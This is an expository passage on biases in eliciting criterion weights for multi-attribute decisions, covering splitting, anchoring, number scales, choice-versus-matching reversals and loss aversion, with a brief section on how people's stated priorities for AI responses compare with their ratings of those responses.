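Hierarchical weighting removes the effect of splitting here, but the same pull towards equal weights causes a different problem when objectives have different numbers of parts. Marttunen and colleagues imagine one objective with two parts and another with five, where all seven parts matter equally. Each part should get a seventh of the weight (0.143), so the larger objective should get 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. With flat weighting, a pull towards equal weights does no harm, because equal weights are correct. With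 hierarchical weighting, the 30% pull gives the objectives 0.35 and 0.65 instead of 0.286 and 0.714. Each part of the smaller objective then gets 0.175, and each part of the larger one gets 0.13. If people gave both objectives 0.5, the parts would get 0.25 and 0.10.

Marttunen and colleagues call this asymmetry bias. To avoid it, people comparing headings such as "environment" and "economy" would have to keep track of how many parts each objective has and the range of every part, which is difficult. The headings have no obvious ranges of their own, so people may well base their answers on the words alone.

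Some analysts use both hierarchical and flat weighting as a check. In *Value contribution of trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab*, an evaluation of a colorectal cancer treatment in Catalonia, an expert panel used both to correct for possible bias. However, the panel divided 100 points in the hierarchical round and used a scale from 1 to 5 in the flat one, so any mismatch could have come from the difference in scales.

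### Asymmetry in real applications

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments, often with students and hypothetical decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 61 environmental and energy applications from 25 countries, which contained 230 sets of weights. The lists had between 3 and 51 criteria, with a mean of 14.6. Most applications used hierarchical weighting, and only one paper reported using flat weighting.

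In 23 of the applications, the objectives had unequal numbers of criteria and the papers gave several sets of weights, 103 in total. In 71% of these sets, criteria under the objective with the fewest criteria had more weight on average than those under the objective with the most.

Whether the low weights in a large branch reflect a bias depends on what its parts are. If the branch divides one concern finely, as "travel time" and "travel cost" divide the commute, each part should have a low weight, and careful people would produce the same pattern. Low weights are more suspicious if the branch collects many separate concerns. More worryingly, in 32% of the sets, the ratio between the average weights was within 30% of the ratio between the numbers of parts. This would happen if people gave both branches about the same total weight regardless of what was in them.

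Marttunen and colleagues also examined 20 sets in which the criterion with the highest weight belonged to an objective that did not have the highest weight. In 17 of them, that objective had the fewest parts. This adds little, because an objective with less weight can contain the top criterion only if it has few parts or its weight is divided very unevenly among them.

The most important criterion also had less weight in longer lists, averaging 0.40 in lists of up to five criteria but only 0.18 in lists of more than 15. In three applications with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight least important criteria together weighed as much as the most important one. Cost had a mean weight of 0.15 as a main objective and 0.10 as part of a broader one. This fits earlier experiments in which criteria received more weight when they were placed at a higher level.

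However, these comparisons are between different decisions, and cost may simply have mattered more where analysts made it a main objective. Marttunen and colleagues also chose applications to cover a range of list sizes rather than sampling at random, and Finnish and Swiss cases are overrepresented.

### Whether people spread weights too evenly

Equalising bias is the tendency to give criteria weights that are too similar. Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of it when they compared the weights of the main objectives in 96 sets. The highest weight in a set averaged 0.43 and the lowest 0.15, and the lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of the sets.

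Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, found equalizing bias when they asked 146 university students to weight criteria for choosing a mode of public transport, using five methods and both flat and hierarchical lists. The bias was greater with SMART, swing weighting and point allocation than with AHP and the best-worst method. Hierarchical lists reduced the bias in all five.

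Differences in weighting methods and participants may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Most of the real applications used hierarchical weighting and 20 of the 61 used AHP, so Rezaei and colleagues would expect relatively little equalising in Marttunen and colleagues' sample. The participants in these applications were also mostly stakeholders and experts, who probably cared more about the outcome than students in a hypothetical exercise. People with no clear preference may find equal weights an easy answer.

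Weights can be more even than a person's true weights without being close to equal. In the table above, a 30% pull towards equality changes the tenant's weight for rent from 0.588 to 0.512 and her weight for the shops from 0.118 to 0.182. The new weights still look like those of someone with strong preferences. People who gave average weights of 0.43 and 0.15 in real applications could have been pulled towards equality in the same way, and Marttunen and colleagues' test would not have detected it.

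The method with the least even weights is not necessarily the most accurate, because hierarchical weighting can exaggerate differences through multiplication alone. Suppose someone scores every pair 60 to 40, first for two objectives and then for the two parts of each. The final weights are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so the largest is 2.25 times the smallest, although no single answer implied a ratio above 1.5. Still, *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* presents evidence that SMART and swing weighting give too much weight to less important criteria, which supports treating some of the evenness as error. It is hard to tell how much without knowing people's true weights.

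### Merged and missing criteria

Analysts can't avoid these effects by always using short lists, and neither a short list nor a long one is obviously neutral. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues warn of an "inverse splitting bias", in which a merged criterion gets less weight than its parts would have had separately.

Leaving out a criterion has a more direct effect. If the analyst drops distance to the shops, the tenant's weights become 0.667 for rent and 0.333 for the commute. A kilometre of commuting is still worth 45 euros, but being far from the shops no longer counts against a flat. If the flat nearer to work had cost 1,160 euros instead of 1,200, it would have been 35 euros worse than the cheaper flat when the list included the shops, and 10 euros better when it didn't.

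Replacing a criterion with something easier to measure can also distort weights. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave emissions too much weight relative to illness, the outcome emissions were meant to represent.

The people who write the list of criteria may influence the result before anyone assigns a weight. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that stakeholders describe their own field in great detail and want to include objectives that favour the option they prefer. With flat weighting, a field described in more detail is likely to receive more weight for that reason alone. Software that makes some criteria more prominent might also increase their weight.

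### Whether some of the change is learning

A defender of long lists could argue that the higher weight is better because people forget things they care about. Bond and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2008, when people had difficulty recognising their own objectives without help in hypothetical personal decisions.

Perhaps the tenant forgot about fares when she scored the commute at 50. In that case the 50 points covered only travel time, and she should add 10 for fares to correct the omission. A kilometre is then worth 54 euros to her, and she still prefers the cheaper flat. But forgetting cannot explain a score of 25 for fares, because they are worth only 10 by her own valuation of rent.

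The experiments suggest that learning explains at most part of the effect. If people had discovered that they cared more about a criterion, the change should appear just as strongly when they judge whole options, but Weber and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect there. The lake study is harder to explain as learning. *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, a master's thesis on the same regulation problem, reports that the bias was the same size whether the environmental or the economic criteria were divided. Residents might well have overlooked something on one side, but it would be odd if they had overlooked equally important things on both. Weight that grows in proportion to the number of criteria, whichever side the analyst divides, looks much more like a response to the length of the list.

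An experimenter could test this more directly by merging the parts again and asking for new weights. The tenant's score for the commute should stay near 60 if she had remembered something about fares, but fall back towards 50 if the longer list alone had raised it.

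## Starting points, reference criteria and number scales

After choosing the criteria and their ranges, the analyst still has to choose a starting number for the questions and something to compare each criterion with. Both choices can change the weights. The usual explanation is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, while those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

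Every elicitation method gives the tenant a starting point. SMART starts from 10 points, swing weighting from 100, and the tradeoff procedure from the worst level of whichever criterion she has to adjust.

### The same tradeoff in two directions

The standard tradeoff procedure compares every criterion with the most important one, but an analyst could just as well use the least important one. The tenant would then start from a 15 km commute and shorten it until the improvement was worth as much to her as having the shops 100 m away instead of 500 m. Having the shops closer is worth 180 euros to her and each kilometre off the commute is worth 45 euros, so she should stop at 11 km.

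Three answers are enough to weight her criteria in both directions. Let $q$ be the share of the rent range that matches the full cut in the commute, $s$ the share of the rent range that matches the full move on the shops, and $p$ the share of the commute range that matches the same move on the shops. Her true values are $q = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $p = 0.4$. The commute's weight relative to rent is $q$ if she compares the two directly and $s/p$ if she compares each with the shops. The two results agree only if $q \times p = s$.

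Sun and colleagues asked their 336 participants these three questions, using each person's ranking of the criteria. They then calculated the weights with each person's value functions. The means were as follows.

| Criterion, by the person's own ranking | Compared with the most important | Compared with the least important | Both directions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
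| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant for all three criteria. For a tenant with these weights and linear values, who ranks rent first and the commute second, a kilometre of commuting is worth 41 euros in one direction and 54 in the other. The 900-euro flat beats the 1,200-euro flat both times, but its lead falls from 103 euros to 24.

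Some individuals' weights differed far more than the averages did, by as much as 0.655 on the middle criterion. Too little adjustment is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and some participants probably misunderstood the questions. Sun and colleagues had already excluded 68 people for giving answers outside the ranges or identical answers about their value functions.

They explain the average difference by suggesting that people start from the worst level and stop adjusting too soon. Suppose the tenant makes only 80% of the adjustment she should. When asked what rent would match the full cut in the commute, she stops at 1,140 euros instead of 1,050, which makes a kilometre seem worth only 36 euros. When asked what commute would match the move on the shops, she stops at 11.8 km instead of 11. Now 3.2 km seem to be worth 180 euros, or 56 euros per kilometre. The same mistake lowers the commute's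 weight when she adjusts the rent and raises it when she adjusts the commute.

The experiment has one main finding, that $q \times p$ tends to be smaller than $s$, and the three rows of the table are not independent evidence. Both directions use the same comparison between the most and least important criteria, so each person's ratio between those two weights is the same in both. If the middle weight falls, the other two must rise.

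That finding fits anchoring but does not establish it, because nobody in the experiment started from the best level instead of the worst. The same researchers varied the starting point in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), where 320 people looked for the midpoint in value of a criterion's range. Different starting points led to different value functions, which can also change tradeoff weights. If a starting point moved the tenant's midpoint for rent from 1,050 to 1,100 euros, the value of her answer of 1,050 would rise from 0.5 to about 0.55, and the commute's weight relative to rent would rise by a tenth.

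Other causes could produce a mismatch between two sets of tradeoffs. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, found that tradeoff weights shift with loss aversion and with the option people regard as the status quo.

Psychologists also disagree about how anchoring works. The explanation above requires people to adjust in one direction from an anchor, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, propose that people avoid adjustments that look extreme. In their experiments, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the maximum allowed. If this applies to tradeoffs, the tenant might lower the rent further on a form that goes down to 300 euros than on one that stops at 600,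 even though the extra rents are irrelevant.

### Whether using both directions removes the bias

*Best-worst tradeoff method* (Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei, 2022) presents a procedure that uses both directions. It calculates weights as the best-worst method does, but from tradeoffs instead of judgements of importance. Sun and colleagues tested it as a remedy for anchoring and concluded that it works, because the combined weights generally fell between the two sets of weights elicited in one direction only.

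This is weak evidence, because the combined weights come from the same three answers, and a compromise between two numbers lies between them even if the true value doesn't. With three criteria, the method always gives the least important criterion the same weight as the comparisons with that criterion do, so its weight isn't a compromise and both columns show 0.116.

The compromise may or may not be closer to the person's values, depending on which answers are wrong. The table below shows the method applied to the tenant, whose true exchange rate is 45 euros per kilometre.

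| Errors in her answers | Compared with rent | Compared with the shops | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent–commute and commute–shops answers 20% too low | 36 | 56 | 44 |
| All three answers 20% too low | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| Only the shared rent–shops answer wrong, 25% too high | 45 | 56 | 50 |

In all three rows, the commute gets less weight in comparisons with rent, as Sun and colleagues found. But the combined weights give the best exchange rate only in the first row. In the other two, one direction already gave the right rate, and combining it with the other made the rate worse.

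Sun and colleagues assume the first row, since they treat the shared answer as correct. This simplifies the mathematics but is hard to justify psychologically, because the shared question also starts from the worst rent. If people adjust too little in the other questions, they should do so in this one too. The third row is also plausible, because someone might not want to name a very small change in rent and so overstate what the shops are worth.

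A simulation of rankings has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues generated 100 sets of five flats and ranked the flats in each set using each person's weights and value functions. The rankings from the two directions had an average correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order. On average, about one and a half of the ten possible pairs of flats swapped places, so the choice of reference criterion clearly matters. The combined weights agreed better with each direction (0.81 and 0.87) than the directions did with each other, but any compromise would probably do that.

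The researchers also argue that the method makes people "consider the opposite", a technique that has reduced anchoring in other experiments. But people in those experiments had to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong, whereas here they only answered another question. The full method checks for inconsistent answers and lets people revise them, but the experiment left this step out.

Participant 64's answers implied that the full cut in the commute was worth 0.42 times the full drop in rent when the two were compared directly, but 0.5 times when they were compared by way of the shops. This inconsistency might have been the most useful part of the answers, but the calculation gave 0.45, and the participant was not asked which answer was wrong.

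### Starting from 10 or from 100

SMART and swing weighting are simpler to compare because they start at opposite ends of the scale. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan had 146 university students in Tehran weight cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort for a choice of public transport. Each student used SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method in random order. The mean weights below come from the 84 students who named the same most and least important criteria with all three methods.

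| Criterion, by importance | Swing weighting | SMART | Best-worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Fourth | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

People may give different weights with SMART and swing weighting because they stay near the starting number. A step of ten points doubles a score of 10 but takes only a tenth off a score of 100. In *On the Convergence of Multiattribute Weighting Methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 2001), one participant gave three criteria 40, 20 and 10 points with SMART, and 100, 90 and 70 with swing weighting. If the tenant gave those scores to rent, the commute and the shops, a kilometre of commuting would be worth 45 euros with SMART and 81 with swing weighting.

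Both methods may give the wrong weights. Suppose the tenant's true scores are 100, 50 and 20. If she starts at 100 and stops too soon on the way down, her weights will be too even. If she starts at 10 and stops too soon on the way up, they may be too even as well. Rezaei and colleagues therefore believe that both methods make weights too even, and that the best-worst method is less biased because its weights are further apart.

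Their own formal argument doesn't support this. They assume that SMART scores fall short of the true scores by a smaller proportion as criteria become more important, which would push the weights further apart than they should be. For SMART to make weights too even, the proportional shortfall would have to grow with importance. This is plausible, since the least important criterion starts at 10 and needs no adjustment, but then the proof that SMART weights are more spread out than swing weights fails.

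Better support comes from a task with a known answer. Rezaei (2021), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, had people use SMART and swing weighting to estimate quantities from graphics, then compared their answers with the actual proportions. With both methods, people overestimated the smaller quantities and underestimated the larger ones. The SMART estimates were more spread out than the swing estimates, by about 0.02 at each end.

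This shows that the two methods can distort answers even when it is clear what the person is trying to report. But people may judge the value of a shorter commute quite differently from the size of something on a screen. A starting point could matter more when people are unsure of the answer. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* describes 11 experiments with 3,552 adults in which anchoring effects grew with the size of the quantity, because people judge larger quantities less precisely. A tenant who has never thought about the value of a kilometre might be easier to influence than one who has just moved house.

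The 2021 task tested only SMART and swing weighting, so it doesn't show that the best-worst method is accurate. That method's scale from 1 to 9 might be another reason why its weights are so far apart.

### Round numbers and verbal scales

The participant with scores of 40, 20 and 10 was one of 407 people, mostly students, in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment. Each person thought of three possible jobs, chose two to five criteria, and weighted the criteria with five methods, including one of four versions of AHP. The figures here come from the 1997 working paper on the experiment.

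Direct rating, swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure gave fairly similar results. On average, they gave the most important criterion 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second most important. The ratio was slightly higher with SMART, at 1.5 to 1.8, and far higher with AHP's usual scale from 1 to 9, at about 3.8.

Much of that gap comes from the scale. With two criteria, an answer of 3 gives the more important one a weight of 0.75, so the single step from "equally important" to "slightly more important" covers most of the distance between 0.5 and the maximum of 0.9. Salo and Hämäläinen designed a balanced scale that spaces the weights evenly.

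| Answer | Usual ratio | Resulting weight | Balanced ratio | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally important | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Slightly more important | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Strongly more important | 5 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Very strongly more important | 7 | 0.88 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Extremely more important | 9 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.90 |

If the tenant says that rent is slightly more important than the commute, a kilometre is worth 30 euros on the usual scale and 60 on the balanced one. The difference comes entirely from how the analyst converts her words into numbers. In the experiment, the balanced scale reduced the average ratio between the top two criteria from about 3.8 to 2.3.

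The balanced scale also made people's answers more consistent, partly because of its arithmetic. If rent is strongly more important than the commute, and the commute strongly more important than the shops, consistency on the usual scale requires a ratio of 25 between rent and the shops, but that scale stops at 9. On the balanced scale, it requires a ratio of about 5.4, which is close to one of the steps.

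Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen see signs here, too, that scores mostly reflect the order of the criteria. Many people preferred round numbers, with 44% using only multiples of ten in SMART and 62% in swing weighting. Few went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing weighting, so the ratio between two criteria rarely exceeded 10.

Their other evidence is less convincing. As in Weber and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of the highest weight to the lowest grew with the number of criteria (in swing weighting, from 2.3 with two criteria to 3.5 with five). But a longer list is more likely to include something unimportant, so careful answers could produce the same pattern.

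They also report that people used each verbal answer equally often on both AHP scales, as if they ignored the numbers attached to the words. But the published percentages suggest that people adjusted somewhat. Answers stronger than "strongly more important" made up 30% on the usual scale and 45% on the balanced one. People apparently noticed that the balanced numbers were smaller and chose stronger words, but not nearly enough to produce the same weights.

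Round numbers might also help explain why weights don't follow the range of outcomes, if people use them only to show the order of the criteria. The tenant might then leave her numbers unchanged until the order changes. Rounding alone can't explain Fischer's range sensitivity index of 0.62 for swing weighting. When the tenant's commute score should fall from 50 to 25, someone who uses only multiples of ten would have to say 20 or 30. That gives an index of 1.2 or 0.8, and the errors should roughly average out.

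Despite the differences in weights, all five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of participants. When participants saw the final scores without knowing which method had produced them, they were about equally satisfied with each method's results. Average ratings ranged from 2.4 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Participants' satisfaction therefore gives an analyst little help in choosing between the methods.

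Tasks with known answers are more informative. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1989 experiment by Schoner and Wedley in which AHP was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART, and a later experiment in which the balanced scale was more accurate than the usual one. So weights can be too far apart as well as too close together, and the wide spread of the best-worst weights in Tehran could be an error in the opposite direction from swing weighting's. Repeating the Tehran comparison with a balanced scale would show how much of the spread comes from using two reference criteria and how much from the number scale.

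## Choosing, matching and the wording of outcomes

An analyst who distrusts scores and verbal scales can instead ask the tenant to compare whole flats and infer the weights from her answers. The tenant can choose between two flats, or match them by filling in a missing value that makes them equally good. The tradeoff procedure is a form of matching.

Choosing and matching should give the same exchange rate between attributes. Suppose one flat costs 900 euros a month and is 12 km from work, and an otherwise identical flat is 6 km from work. Asked what rent would make the second flat as good as the first, a tenant says 1,170 euros, which values each of the 6 km saved at 45 euros. If the landlord then asks for only 1,100 euros, she should take the second flat. Choosing the cheaper one would imply that she values a kilometre at less than about 33 euros. In experiments, people often contradict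 their matching answers in this way, choosing the option that is better on the attribute that matters most to them, which in this example would be rent.

### The traffic problem

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) built a general theory on this mismatch in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. One of their problems stated that traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year in Israel and described two safety programmes.

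| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Yearly cost | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million | 67% |
| Y | 570 | $12 million | 33% |

Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers imply which programme they preferred. For example, someone who thinks X would be as attractive as Y if X cost $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% preferred X.

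Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Two-thirds of the people who chose were willing to pay at least that much, but almost none of those who matched were. The person who filled in $40 million would be valuing a life at $400,000.

Different people did the choosing and the matching, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, although the gap between 67% and 4% is far too large to be due to chance differences between the groups. Slovic had found a similar pattern within individuals in 1975. Participants adjusted pairs of options to make them equal in value, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, and chose between the same options in a later session. If they had been indifferent, they would have had no reason to favour either option systematically, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the more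 important criterion.

This is the prominence effect: the more important criterion counts for more in choice than in matching. Tversky and colleagues describe it with a contingent weighting model, in which the weights depend on the task. For two criteria, a simple additive version is

$$V_t(a) = \alpha_t \, v_1(a_1) + \beta_t \, v_2(a_2)$$

where *t* is the task, either choice or matching, and criterion 1 is the more important one. The value functions stay the same, but the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ can change. The prominence effect is then

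$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{choice}}}{\beta_{\text{choice}}} > \frac{\alpha_{\text{matching}}}{\beta_{\text{matching}}}$$

The tenant's matching answers give rent twice the weight of the commute, so a kilometre is worth 45 euros. If the ratio rises to 3 when she chooses, a kilometre is worth only 30 euros, and she will turn down the flat at 1,100 euros even though it is a bargain by her matching answers.

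The contingent weighting model assumes that people combine the criteria in the same way in every task and change only the weights. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute this. In three experiments, people either rated how attractive gambles were or stated the most they would pay for them, and the two tasks produced different orders of preference. The model did not fit the data. They propose that the elicitation method changes how people combine information. If the tenant adds up advantages in one task and does something else in another, no pair of additive weights will describe both. However, the experiments compared two kinds of judgement about gambles, so the results are less directly about choosing and matching.

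### Reasons and goals

Tversky and colleagues think choosing encourages simpler, more qualitative reasoning. A person can pick the option that is better on the most important criterion, which is easier to do and to defend than working out a trade-off. "It saves more lives" is a good reason for choosing X, but it doesn't help someone who has to write down a cost.

In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) extended the comparison to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the more important criterion when they chose and when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. They did so less when they matched options or stated what each was worth in money. Ratings fell in between. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether a task calls for qualitative or quantitative thinking, rather than on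 anything unique to choice.

Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999), in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, propose another explanation, which is that the prominent criterion gets more weight when the goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Someone trying to tell two flats apart looks for a decisive difference, most obviously on the most important criterion, while someone trying to make them equal has to pay attention to what each one lacks.

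The two explanations lead to different predictions about a procedure that analysts often use. An analyst can find the rent at which the tenant is indifferent between the flats by offering her a series of choices and adjusting the rent after each one. Every answer is a choice, but the purpose of the series is to equate the flats. If the form of the answer matters most, her answers should resemble ordinary choices. If the goal matters most, they should depend on whether she thinks she is picking a flat or helping to equate the two. Fischer and colleagues tested their goal-based explanation on this procedure, among others, and report that three studies strongly support it and cast doubt on competing explanations. An analyst might therefore change the weights just by explaining what the questions are for.

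### Answers in a criterion's own units

Matching has its own problem, scale compatibility, in which a criterion gains weight when people answer in its units. According to Slovic, this happens because converting one kind of quantity into another takes effort and introduces errors, and because asking for an answer in euros draws attention to whatever is already in euros.

Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, found that people's trade-offs between two criteria depended on which one they adjusted to offset a change in the other. Earlier researchers had attributed a similar inconsistency to framing, the way a question describes the outcomes. Delquié controlled for framing and the inconsistency remained. The results supported the view that a criterion gets more weight when it serves as the "currency" for offsetting changes in the other.

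Scale compatibility predicts that the tenant will put a lower euro value on a kilometre when she answers in euros than when she answers in kilometres. Anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a starting value, would have the same effect, so Sun and colleagues' tradeoff experiment cannot distinguish the two. Scale compatibility might also explain why Fischer's tradeoff weights favoured the most important criterion, if participants gave their answers in its units.

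The best-known evidence comes from gambles. In a 1973 study by Lichtenstein and Slovic, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one.

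This is a preference reversal, and scale compatibility offers an explanation. A price is in the same units as the prize, so a large prize has more influence on a price than on a choice. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing some of the money prizes with non-monetary ones, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% but did not disappear, so scale compatibility can't be the only cause. Prominence could explain some of the rest, if people consider the probability of winning most important when they choose.

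The same reversal happens without any risk. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. These results are about the order of two options, so they don't directly give weights. But a delayed payment is an option with two criteria, the amount and the wait, and the additive model would produce this reversal if the amount had more weight in pricing than in choice.

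The economists Grether and Plott tested whether the reversals came from carelessness or badly designed experiments. They listed 13 possible explanations that would have made reversals irrelevant to economics, including the fact that psychologists had run the studies. They designed experiments to deal with these explanations and still found reversals. Other economists did eventually eliminate reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent when someone weights criteria for a new airport.

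Prominence and scale compatibility can have opposite effects. If rent is the tenant's most important criterion, prominence gives it more weight when she chooses, but scale compatibility gives it more weight when she matches flats by filling in a rent. The two effects reinforce each other when people answer in terms of a less important criterion. In an experiment by Irwin and colleagues, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. People may therefore value environmental benefits less when asked to price them than when asked to choose.

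### When the right weights are known

When two tasks give different results, the difference doesn't show which task is wrong. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, solved this problem by telling people what to value. They asked 80 business students to imagine working for a company that sold ski holidays. Bars without numbers showed how much the company valued each level of five criteria, so the students could not just calculate the answers. After some training, each student made 18 choices among three trips, rated 18 trips and matched 18 pairs, and earned more for accurate answers. A second experiment, with 60 students, used values that did not rise evenly from the worst level to the best.

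The table shows how far the values implied by the students' answers were from the company's.

| Error | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the most important criterion, first experiment | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Weight of the most important criterion, second experiment | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Share of value between the worst and middle levels, first experiment | +39% | +18% | +6% |
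| Share of value between the worst and middle levels, second experiment | +30% | +21% | −5% |

Students always gave their matching answers in the units of the most important criterion, so scale compatibility predicts the extra weight it received. In the first experiment its weight should have been 0.36, and an error of 46% raises it to about 0.53. The effect on exchange rates is larger because the other criteria lose weight at the same time. Measured in units of the matching criterion, they are worth only about half of what they should be. The same error would cut the tenant's price for a kilometre from 45 euros to about 23.

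Matching still weighted the remaining criteria almost correctly relative to one another, so a tenant who prices both the commute and the shops in euros may undervalue both and still get the ratio between them right. Huber and colleagues also cite a 1991 experiment by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt in which pricing every other criterion gave price ten times the importance it had under three other methods, including swing weighting. The ski experiments suggest that the error in such weights is mostly in the weight of price.

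Choice showed no prominence effect. The weight of the most important criterion was slightly but not significantly too low, and the students weighted the top few criteria too equally. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, because most of them used two criteria rather than five and asked people about their own preferences. The students also had the company's values in front of them, which made it harder to justify looking at only one criterion. Perhaps prominence arises while people work out what they want, whereas scale compatibility arises even when they already know and only have to express it.

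The students' confidence was a poor guide to these errors. In the first experiment, they rated it at 63 out of 100 for choice and 43 for matching, but matching was more accurate for every criterion except the one they answered in.

### Gains and losses

In *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, Weber and Borcherding (1993) reviewed the research on what influences weights, because analysts can try to avoid or reduce only the influences they know about. Wording outcomes as gains or losses could be one such influence. Swing weighting normally starts from the worst flat, so the tenant thinks about saving 900 euros and cutting 10 km. An analyst could instead start from the best flat and ask how bad it would be to pay 900 euros more or travel 10 km further. Both versions cover the same ranges, so they should produce the same weights.

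People often react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. This alone would not change the weights. If every loss counts $\lambda$ times as much as the equivalent gain, the new weights are

$$\frac{\lambda w_i}{\sum_j \lambda w_j} = w_i$$

because $\lambda$ cancels out. Wording matters only if people are more averse to losses on some criteria than on others, or if the analyst describes some criteria as gains and others as losses. Suppose losses count double, and the form describes a lower rent as a saving but a longer commute as a loss. The tenant's commute score rises from 50 to 100, and the implied exchange rate rises from 45 to 90 euros per kilometre.

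Loss aversion affects tradeoffs more because they usually involve giving something up. If the tenant compares other flats with her current one and losses count double, she will pay only 22.50 euros more in rent to live a kilometre closer to work, but will want 90 euros off to live a kilometre further away. When she states how much extra rent she would pay, loss aversion and scale compatibility both lower the value she puts on a kilometre, so we can't tell from her answer which is responsible.

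The evidence that the wording of outcomes affects weights is much weaker than the evidence for scale compatibility. Sun's finding that trade-off weights shift with loss aversion and the status quo is the most relevant, but it concerns what people treat as their starting position rather than how the question is worded. Delquié's results show that trade-offs can be inconsistent without framing, but leave open how much framing adds to the inconsistency.

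The ski experiments provide some indirect evidence. Students who were choosing or rating gave too much value to the step from the worst level to the middle one (last two rows of the table). In the first experiment, that step should have accounted for half of the value, but in choices it accounted for about 70%. Students may have treated the middle level as normal and anything worse as a loss. This would be an error even if they disliked losses themselves, because they were reporting a company's values. But they may instead have ruled out any trip with a very bad feature, which would look the same in the data. In either case, the error is in the value functions rather than the weights, and the experiments did not vary the wording of the outcomes.

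In a proper test, researchers would describe the same swings as gains to one group and as losses to another, then compare the normalised weights. Few experiments have done this. Mixed wording probably distorts weights, but there is no dependable estimate of how much.

### Telling an AI system what matters

People now describe their preferences to AI systems as well as to analysts, and two studies from 2026 compare what they say with what they choose or reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public dataset from late 2023. In a survey, 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's responses, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then had conversations in which up to four AI models answered the same opening message, and rated 29,347 of the answers.

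The researchers used regression to estimate how many rating points each feature of a response was worth. These estimates are weights in a sense, but they are measured per standard deviation of a feature and do not sum to one. The survey questions were about importance in general and gave no ranges. A mismatch between the estimates and the survey answers is therefore not clear evidence of a violation of procedure invariance.

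Response length, which the survey had not asked about, had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length was worth 5.56 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues first measured the seven qualities in the survey using simple features of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. With these measures, people who considered a quality more important gave only 0.08 extra points for it per standard deviation of importance, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response, the figure was 0.93.

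So people's stated priorities had some connection with their ratings, but not with the features that were easiest to count. The tenant might likewise say that a short commute is important and mean an easy journey rather than a small number of kilometres. Part of the improvement may simply be because averaging many people's perceptions produces a less noisy measure than counting phrases.

More specific statements were more informative. The weight people gave to length fell by 0.78 points for each standard deviation increase in how often they had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. Their relative ratings of the seven qualities did not predict this.

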